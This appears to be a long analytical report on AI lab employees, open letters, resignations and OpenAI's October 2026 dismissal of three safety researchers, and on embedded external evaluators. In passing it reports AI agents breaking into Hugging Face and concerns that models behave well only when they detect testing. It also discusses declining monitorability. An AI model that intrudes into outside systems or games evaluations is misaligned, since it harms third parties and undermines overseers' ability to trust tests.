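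Two Axios articles differ on who at OpenAI helped shape the letter. *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company's researchers helped, while *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself did. The difference matters because researchers who helped on their own initiative could have been acting as members of a wider community, but if the company helped, it was editing a petition from its own staff.

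People outside the labs had been calling for a slowdown for years, but the letter's milder version of the idea owes more to insiders. Jasmine Wang of OpenAI helped coin the term "pacing", and Anthropic had argued in research published in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately. The letter repeats that argument in similar words, so it seems to put an old demand from the community in a form that the companies were already using.

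### What a signature shows

Signing was fairly safe for most people. The signatories included Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders at Anthropic, among them Jared Kaplan, as well as Pachocki and Chen from OpenAI's leadership. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that both companies also officially endorsed the letter. An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the company's leaders, so the letter is weak evidence that staff would stand up to management.

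About 86% of the 1,324 people on Willison's list had signed by launch day, so most of them probably signed before their companies' public endorsements. But they may well have known which of their leaders had signed.

Meta's signatories, by contrast, were at odds with their chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. On the day of the letter, he argued for making superintelligence widely available, and Semafor reported that he disagreed with the petition's supporters. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had also signed, which must have made signing easier for the others.

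The letter is better evidence that employees of rival companies can state a common position. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed because it would help create common knowledge: people at each lab worry about the race, know that people at the other labs worry too, and know that the others know this about them. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once this common knowledge existed across the labs and in China.

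If every lab would rather slow down as long as the others did, common knowledge could solve much of the problem. But Axios describes the labs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by racing ahead while the others hold back. In that case, a lab that knew its rivals were worried would be more tempted to race. The labs would need a way to catch and penalise anyone who cheated, which is a good reason to want verification tools.

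### The anonymous signatories

Of the 1,134 people on the launch list, 267, or 24%, signed anonymously. That is a lot for a letter that so many senior people signed. Some may have feared a manager who disagreed with the company's leaders, and others may have worried about future employers or online abuse. One OpenAI employee who signed by name reassured "accelerationist followers" that the goal was not to stop AI forever.

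Signing anonymously also doesn't improve anyone's standing with outside colleagues. Private conviction therefore explains these 267 signatures better than concern for reputation does, though some of these people may have signed because a friend asked them to. The public list can't show whether their convictions came from the AI safety community.

### Demands on governments and on employers

The signatories wanted the US government to undertake a difficult diplomatic project, but they did not ask their employers for anything, including researchers or money to develop the tools.

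There are good reasons to go to a government first. One is the collective action problem that Anthropic had cited when it dropped its promise to pause. Some signatories also pointed out that competition law could stop labs from making a deal among themselves. But a lab can publish more about its unreleased models, or move staff into safety work, without its competitors' agreement.

Some signatories wanted such things and said so in comments they attached under their own names, in a personal capacity. Schulman hoped the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more transparency about how companies train models and use them internally. Grace Atwood of Anthropic complained that safety gets a moment of attention before everyone returns to the race, and Swante Scholz of Google worried that "my company is contributing" to that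 race.

Other signatories had doubts about pacing itself. Danny Sawyer of Google thought it would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to improvising in a crisis. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines warned that many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in a few hands. Joshua Achiam, who had rejected the case for relying on chains of thought, signed but hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". The signatories thus agreed on preparing to slow down, but not on whether or when to do it.

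Lab employees have made demands of their own leaders before. In 2024, some asked for a right to warn the public about risks. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI called on their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for autonomous weapons or surveillance of US citizens. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the letter's call for those leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together". Its organisers were not affiliated with any AI company, but Engadget reports that all the signatories were verified employees. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines. The February letter may not have caused this, but its readers, unlike those of the July letter, could at least check whether OpenAI did what its employees wanted.

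In September the lawmakers behind three state AI laws made the opposite request. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they asked the labs to agree on a pacing framework among themselves. Pachocki moved in the same direction. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. This standard was tougher than the letter's and applied to OpenAI.

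By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training. Fortune attributes the pauses partly to growing concern among employees, but Altman had already said OpenAI paused because of the Hugging Face incident, which seems the more likely cause.

### The researchers who faulted their leaders

In November, Axios reported a much sharper disagreement inside the companies, between ordinary researchers and executives, over how fast to develop AI. Its report, summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks*, drew on more than 20 interviews with people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some staff feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused their leaders of putting competition ahead of safety. One worry was that models can recognise when they are being tested and behave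 well only then.

Some people thought the companies should pause training new models. Others were confident that humans could stay in control even if AI became far more capable. Amodei said that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict, and that Anthropic would not speed up until it was confident enough in its models' safety. Both companies went on building more powerful systems.

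This is closer to Joan's situation than the letter is, because these people thought their own employer was doing something wrong at the time. It is also much harder to assess, because twenty interviews can't show how common the complaint was among thousands of employees, and someone "familiar with internal discussions" may not be a researcher.

The summary doesn't name any of the people Axios interviewed. Most of the letter's signatories gave their names when they made a request of the government, while the people who criticized their bosses spoke privately to a reporter. Fear of losing a job could explain the difference, as could confidentiality, since the interviewees were discussing models the public had not seen.

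### Criticism of the letter

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was a step forward but far too mild. It opens with the hope that AI could make the world dramatically better and a warning that this is "not guaranteed". Soares compared this to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve people's commutes when they disagree about whether it will collapse. He also doubted that security measures and oversight would help much against machines that were rapidly making themselves smarter. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control.

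Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was weak, and would have liked the signatories to mention stopping. But he thought the word would have lost them many signatures, and that "pace" was a good choice because people could support it without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. He is probably right about the signatures, since people expressed many reservations even about the mild version. The drawback was that a reader couldn't tell whether a given signatory feared a few more hacked companies or human extinction.

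Another objection, from one of Mowshowitz's readers, was that governments can ignore employees' letters, much as they ignored physicists who opposed nuclear weapons. The reader argued that such letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return after the board removed him. A second reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that officials know they lack expertise, and that a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

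The Trump administration has made little use of that cover. After Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down, the president called such proposals a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China.

### The four questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so its standard was not very different from theirs. Meta's chief executive disagreed with it. The wider community had no single standard, but people like Soares wanted much more than the companies did.

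It is hard to say whether the signatories treated the standard as binding, because it didn't require them to do anything. Pachocki's September statement is better evidence, because he judged every lab by the standard, including his own.

Few of those who signed by name appear to have risked much, though Meta's staff may have risked more than the others. The people who spoke to Axios probably risked more than any of the named signers. Jacob Coxon made a sacrifice when he later resigned from Anthropic, not when he signed as an employee.

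The signatories all worked in the AI industry, and many presumably owned shares in it, but they wanted governments to be able to slow its race. The nonprofits behind the letter were outside the companies, though OpenAI contributed to the text.

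## Resignations at OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026

The signatories of the Pacing the Frontier letter asked nothing of their employers. OpenAI's staff had been much bolder in November 2023, but they were trying to get their chief executive back. On 17 November, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Three days later, most of the company's employees threatened to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned.

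The removal of Sam Altman is the hardest case for the idea that outside standards govern people at AI companies. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to put the company's mission ahead of its investors, and two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had close ties to effective altruism. Nearly the whole staff sided with Altman against the board.

### The letter that brought Altman back

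More than 700 of about 770 employees signed. The total doesn't show how many of the safety staff did, because there were so few of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the following spring, later estimated that only about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of very advanced AI, fewer than the 70 or so employees who didn't sign. But the two leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both signed. Sutskever, who was also a director, had voted to remove Altman three days earlier and now said he deeply regretted it.

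The employees had a lot of money at stake. They had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to survive if the company fell apart. Threatening to quit was also safer than usual, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs at matching pay. Many felt loyal to Altman and to one another, and posted that OpenAI was nothing without its people. Toner said in 2024 that staff had believed the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return at once, and that some were afraid to oppose him. She was defending her own decision, but so many employees signed that anyone who didn't would have stood out.

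Even so, the letter is weaker evidence against outside standards than it appears from the number of signatures. The board never told staff what Altman had done. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive it appointed, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A researcher who cared only about safety could have signed to keep the whole staff from moving to Microsoft, where no nonprofit board would be in charge of them.

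The signatories rejected one demanding standard, complaining that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A nonprofit set up to make AI benefit humanity might in principle have to accept its own company's destruction, but hardly anyone who worked at OpenAI accepted it. Within two days, Altman was on his way back and Toner and McCauley were leaving the board.

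### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported that the team never received close to that amount.

Leike and Sutskever resigned in May 2024, six months after signing the letter, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. In a post quoted by American Bazaar, Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Sutskever, by contrast, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

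William Saunders, another member of the team, had already resigned in February, and OpenAI had dismissed two more members in April, reportedly for leaking information. Kokotajlo told Fortune that by August the group had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. Some may have left for ordinary reasons, such as a better job offer.

Leike's complaint fits the safety community's view that a company should prepare for powerful AI before building it. But OpenAI had set up the team and promised it resources, so he could also have been asking the company to keep its own promise. He did not need the community's money or a job at a nonprofit, because he joined Anthropic the same month. Sutskever founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence, so the best-known departures of 2024 both led to other AI companies.

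### Equity in exchange for silence

Few of the people leaving OpenAI publicly explained why, and in May 2024 Vox reported one reason for their silence. OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth far more than their salary.

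Kokotajlo resigned in April and refused to sign. He stood to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, which he said was at least 85% of his family's net worth. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said he resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely about the industry.

Of all the departures, his is the best evidence that an outside audience mattered. He gave up the money so that he would be free to tell other people what he thought. If he had only wanted a clear conscience, he could have resigned, signed and kept the money. He had mentioned giving it up in comments on LessWrong before Vox published its story, so the forum's readers were among the first people he told.

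However, he probably held his views before he joined OpenAI in 2022, rather than getting them from the community while he worked there. He had already been a regular on LessWrong for years, and had published a detailed forecast of AI progress on the forum in 2021. The forum may well have influenced him during that earlier period.

OpenAI backed down within a week. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. OpenAI released most former employees from their promise not to criticise it. It also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement, so Kokotajlo kept the equity he had been willing to give up.

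The safety community helped bring this about, although it had no power over OpenAI. Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox stories, had long been involved in effective altruism and knew the forums well. OpenAI also had practical reasons to give in, since the terms looked terrible in public and would have worried potential recruits.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former lab employees published a letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn" the public about risks. They pointed out that the usual protections for whistleblowers cover illegal activity, whereas much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to:

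1. stop using agreements that prevent criticism of risks, and stop punishing it by withholding equity;
2. set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. let staff discuss risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

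The fourth principle would have helped Joan least. She could take her concern about the faulty safety tool to an independent organisation, but if the organisation agreed that four months was a reasonable wait, she would have trouble arguing that the channel had failed. The third principle would at least have let her tell the tool's users she was worried about it, provided the flaw wasn't a trade secret.

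Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Eight had left their companies. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee who signed by name, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said there was nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known academics worried about AI, supported the letter. Some signatories had found work outside the companies. Jacob Hilton was at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of how AI will develop. These jobs made it easier to keep criticising OpenAI, but both men had decided to leave before taking them.

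### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Kokotajlo had to choose between his equity and his freedom to speak. Jacob Coxon seems to have had no agreement forcing that choice when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and news of his resignation reached many more people. Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, though only four months of that were at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

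In a series of seven posts, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff did not grasp how much was at stake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted nobody else to be careful. He said that many senior people were more frightened in private than they admitted to the press, and that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

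Coxon told Axios that his breaking point was the pressure to win combined with the growing difficulty of monitoring models. The safety community had been pressing the labs about monitoring since at least the 2025 paper on chains of thought. Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would have to. He was therefore objecting to the whole race rather than exposing any particular misconduct.

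Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, did so on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Coxon's shares would have started vesting at about that time, when a 0.001% stake would have been worth $15 million.

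On 5 October he testified voluntarily to the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he described his last work at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself. He said that AI now wrote most of the code at these companies and that people no longer checked it very carefully. This charge is more specific than any in his original posts, and an outside inspector with access to the company could investigate it.

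Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that Kokotajlo also testified, under subpoena, as did a researcher who had left Google DeepMind over a contract with the Pentagon. Before leaving, the researcher had tried to change the contract by sending Demis Hassabis, then the head of the lab, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures. Google signed the contract while its policy staff were still reviewing the proposals. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also appeared, and none could quantify the worst risks.

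### Agreeing with Coxon and staying

Some of Coxon's most prominent supporters were still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote that Coxon was right about what people there believed. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning a superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, Hubinger thought the risk from present models was low but was worried about what they might build next.

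Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. At OpenAI, Pachocki called for extreme caution, and two safety employees said the labs should slow down. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks Coxon's first post drew far more views than Leike's resignation (169 million within five days, compared with about 6 million) because a departing employee's claim is much more interesting when current employees confirm it.

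Anthropic officially answered that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, but Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Coxon's resignation probably didn't cause this, though it may have affected the timing or how urgently Amodei wrote. His stated reasons were the speed at which AI was improving itself and the Hugging Face hack, and a company is unlikely to draft such a commitment in four days.

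They still disagreed about what to do. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, whereas Coxon thought a temporary ban might be necessary. Coxon also urged researchers at the labs to consider whether to stay quiet or demand different conditions. Hubinger and Marks had chosen to stay, presumably thinking they could do more good there.

Their choice to stay is easier to defend than it would have been for Coxon. Someone who works on pretraining makes models more capable, so staying adds directly to the danger Coxon described, while leaving slows the company a little. Someone who leads a safety team may find the next serious fault. This argument works only if managers listen and the team's work isn't mainly a way of making the company look responsible. A safety researcher who stays also has to consider whether their replacement would be worse, which is very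 hard to judge impartially.

Other people objected to how Coxon had left. According to paddo, sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* had published an interview with him 18 minutes before his posts, and that three AI policy accounts had shared the posts within 15 minutes. Coxon evidently had some help with publicity, but that doesn't mean anyone talked him into resigning. Critics also emphasized his short time at Anthropic. That is a reasonable objection to relying on his account of the company alone, but Hubinger and Marks had been there much longer and agreed with much of what he said.

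Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports a different criticism from computer security experts, who thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic. Their field has long dealt with systems that fail in unexpected ways, and it gives researchers inside the labs another group to compare themselves with.

### Leavers and the people they leave behind

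Beliefs about the danger don't determine who resigns. Coxon and Hubinger mostly agreed about it, and Nolan notes that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically gave a 10% chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI, close to Hubinger's figure. People who resign publicly are likely to differ from their colleagues in other ways. They may have savings, fewer dependants or better job prospects, and they may care less about the company's opinion of them.

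Reporters also hear from only some of the people who leave. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in 2025. American Bazaar reports that he complained in an internal message that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI. His complaint is close to Joan's problem, but outsiders know about it only because somebody passed the message on. Before May 2024, anyone at OpenAI who signed the exit agreement disappeared from the public record. Those who remained visible were unusually willing to risk their savings, so they were a poor guide to what the others thought.

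The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) argues that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, and would have complained most effectively if they had stayed. Suppose 20 of OpenAI's original 30 safety researchers doubted that the company would act responsibly, and the 14 who left were all among those 20. The share of doubters in the group would have fallen from two-thirds to three-eighths (6 of 16), although nobody had changed their mind. A reporter's impression of the group would then depend on whom they interviewed, since all the leavers doubted the company and most of the remaining staff trusted it.

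Departures can make a company less responsive to the safety community even when each person leaves to uphold its standards. That loss may be justified if the person leaving can say something important that they could not say as an employee, as Kokotajlo could. It is harder to justify if current staff are saying the same thing in public. People who stay are also a biased sample, especially at a company whose shares could make them rich, so a fair study would compare leavers with colleagues who did the same work, held similar beliefs and had as much to lose.

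### The four questions

The outside standard and the employer's differed most clearly over OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI demanded silence from departing employees, and the right to warn signatories thought nobody should have to agree to that. The AI safety research community had no agreed standard for OpenAI's staff to follow in November 2023, and no rule in September 2026 that people who feared extinction should leave Anthropic. Hubinger and Marks could confirm Coxon's account and keep their jobs without losing their standing among safety researchers.

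Kokotajlo treated the freedom to criticise as something he could not sell. Coxon may have felt just as strongly, but he gave the danger to the public as his main reason, not any obligation to other researchers. The staff who wanted Altman back appealed to OpenAI's mission, which they interpreted very differently from the board.

Kokotajlo took the largest known risk, because he expected to lose most of what his family owned. Coxon gave up a job and unvested shares that might have become extremely valuable. Leike left OpenAI but quickly found a similar position at a rival. The signatories of the 2023 letter stood to gain if they got what they asked for.

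Once OpenAI had released the leavers from their agreements, none of them needed their old company's permission to speak, but some financial ties remained. Kokotajlo and Coxon kept equity in OpenAI, so their warnings could have cost them money. Leike's new employer was a competitor of OpenAI and stood to gain from OpenAI's bad publicity. Hubinger and Marks, who supplied much of the support for Coxon's account, depended on Anthropic for their pay and for the models they studied.

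## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni at about the same time. Unlike Kokotajlo and Coxon, they did not decide for themselves when to leave and what to say about it. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. They replied that they had been doing their jobs, which for two of them meant talking to safety researchers elsewhere.

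Their dispute is about contact between a lab's staff and the wider safety community. Every other kind of influence the community has on staff depends on that contact, because outsiders can hardly hold a researcher to their standards if the researcher is afraid to talk to them.

### Who the three were

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He had worked at Anthropic and then at the UK's AISI before joining OpenAI, where he helped write the company's safety strategy.

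Wang first came to OpenAI in 2019 as a policy research intern. She later led a team at AISI. In 2025 she returned to OpenAI and co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research. At OpenAI he tested models for misalignment, worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and coordinated the attempt at a joint commitment on monitorability.

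The three researchers' outside ties, including their work on the 2025 monitorability paper, were probably part of their value to OpenAI. METR had to trust whoever explained the company's records to it, and rival labs were more likely to discuss a joint commitment with someone they already knew. But the same ties meant that the three often dealt with friends and former colleagues, and it is easy to say too much to people you know well.

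### The first nine days of October

*The Wall Street Journal* broke the news on Thursday 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Bloomberg reported the same day that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company did not name the outside organisation that had supposedly received the information (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

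The three researchers wrote a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, a research leader sent staff a memo on Wednesday 7 October, "strongly" agreeing with the letter's recommendations and saying that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The three published the letter the next day, and each also described their own dismissal on X.

OpenAI replied publicly on Friday 9 October, saying of the three researchers that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

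### Three people, three reasons

The three describe different conversations with the company.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety organisations, with a hint that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared company secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and checked in with his managers |
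| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Korbak said he was given the reason for his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, without any examples or written explanation. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied these particular reasons. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. But it said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

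The words "went beyond" suggest that work with the evaluator was at least part of the problem, which supports Korbak's account. But if the company is right about repeated violations, Korbak and Wang have each described only part of the case against them, and they may not know the rest.

The two sides agree on several points. OpenAI invited METR in, and nobody disputes that Korbak was supposed to talk to it. None of the three researchers claims a right to disclose confidential information. Wang admits she opened the email and does not claim she was entitled to read it.

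OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and whether the rules were clear. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. Both could be right, since an employee may know that company secrets are confidential and still not know how much to tell investigators the company has invited to examine its records.

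They also disagree about motive. Balesni called the stated grounds a pretext and believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. It is striking that three safety employees lost their jobs together for what sound like unrelated reasons. But OpenAI tolerated a lot of public worry from its staff that year. The three counted 394 OpenAI employees among the signers of the Pacing the Frontier letter, though this is weak evidence of tolerance because the company also endorsed the letter.

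OpenAI has not disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it, which policies they broke or whether anyone warned them first. It also hasn't said how it treated other employees who did similar things, and that comparison would be the best test of whether the grounds were a pretext. The three had heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them.

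OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of two Superalignment team members it fired in April 2024, is a partial precedent. He said the company's main official reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers about six months earlier. He also said OpenAI told him it would have only warned him if he had not written a memo about security.

Wang may have had such cases in mind when she wrote that the three were not the first people "pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". The three also complained that conduct the company considered normal in September had become grounds for dismissal in October. Aschenbrenner's case weakens that argument, because it had given staff more than two years' notice that OpenAI might treat a document shared with outside researchers as a leak.

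### What the letter argues

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak and colleagues argued that a lab's safety staff see new risks first but need outside experts to work out how to deal with them. That takes close and frequent contact between people who trust one another. If employees have to guess which conversations could get them fired, they will talk to outside experts less, and the company will be more likely to miss something catastrophic. The freedom to have these conversations is therefore itself a safety measure.

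They made three recommendations. OpenAI should:

1. keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR or restrict auditors' access;
2. preserve the monitorability of its most capable models, and not go ahead with anything that would reduce it further for as long as safety depends on it;
3. keep supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside organisations.

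The promise in the first recommendation dated from 12 September, when Sam Altman said that OpenAI would give independent evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access".

In their letter, the three argued that close contact with outsiders was OpenAI's own way of working and that the company was now abandoning it. They did not appeal to any duty above their duty to OpenAI. They ended with the staff's 2023 slogan, "OpenAI is nothing without its people."

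OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments play "a critical role" in safety. But that statement was about formal assessments, which the company arranges under agreed terms, so it doesn't show that the company had also approved of informal conversations.

The best argument for informal contact is that outsiders often don't know what to ask for. METR and Redwood had six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident. A contact could have saved them a day by volunteering that a certain set of records was misleading, which might never have come up if the contact only answered written questions.

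The letter doesn't address a difficulty with the third recommendation. Written rules would stop people guessing, but they might also end the easy, trusting contact that the three wanted to protect. A company's lawyers are likely to draft such rules, and the clearest rule is a short list of people staff may talk to.

OpenAI said it agreed with all three recommendations, but its agreement with the second is hard to believe. Astra's system card had allowed further losses up to an unspecified limit, whereas the three researchers asked OpenAI to accept none. Either the company had adopted a much stricter policy within a month, or it agreed only with the general sentiment.

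### The case for OpenAI

Confidentiality protects a lab's models as well as its profits. Details of a lab's infrastructure could help someone break in and steal a model, and the safety community wants labs to guard against this, as its complaints about Anthropic's security promises showed. A company can't do that if each researcher decides what to share and with which outsiders.

Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared, but he could only remove those he recognised as sensitive. A remark that seems harmless to its author may be very informative to a competitor's engineer who already knows the rest. Balesni's work on commitments between companies must have put him in touch with such people more than most jobs would.

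The community's closeness adds to the risk, because a friend can answer a question over lunch that METR would normally send through an official channel with more protections. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. No public evidence shows that any of the three researchers leaked secrets informally, but a company whose safety staff have many close friends at other labs has good reason to be strict.

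The law also mostly favors the company. Congressman Greg Casar said the dismissals looked like "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation. But Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the think tank LawAI whom Nolan quotes, explained that California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or raise a concern inside their company, not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thought it probably shouldn't protect the second group, but reserved judgement on whether OpenAI had acted rightly. If Joan worked in California and privately warned the other users of her faulty safety tool, she would also lack this protection.

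OpenAI can also defend its refusal to publish the details, since describing the information might reveal it and publicly listing someone's offences could make it harder for them to find another job. But neither reason explains why it would not give the details to the three researchers themselves, and this is the weakest part of its case. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed him for the way he talked to METR without saying what he had said wrong, so he could not defend himself and his colleagues could not learn what to avoid.

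One way to reduce the conflict is to let outside evaluators work inside the company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published ten days before the news broke, argued that such evaluators can see far more than those who test a model from outside, and under stronger security controls. The company can then oversee how its secrets are handled, and employees have less need to describe them to friends elsewhere.

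### What happened to METR and the other evaluators

On 22 September, before it dismissed the three researchers, OpenAI published principles for its outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One was that OpenAI should have time to fix what the assessors find before they publish, which is much the same as what Joan's manager wanted.

On 16 November OpenAI announced that four organisations would work inside it as "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability. OpenAI kept METR, which the three researchers had feared it would drop. It planned for METR to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and to set its own priorities within that run. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI and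 METR had also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

Their other fear, that OpenAI would give auditors much less access, was more accurate. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

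OpenAI defended itself in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) by saying that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but agreed that it fell short of the pledge. OpenAI had never said in detail what employee-like access would mean, so it is impossible to tell whether the dismissals made the terms tighter.

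### New rules for talking to staff

The November agreements came with written rules for contact between assessors and staff, part of what the letter had asked for. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Apollo's terms are the best known. Its assessors may talk freely to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They can also ask OpenAI to approve more people.

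Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

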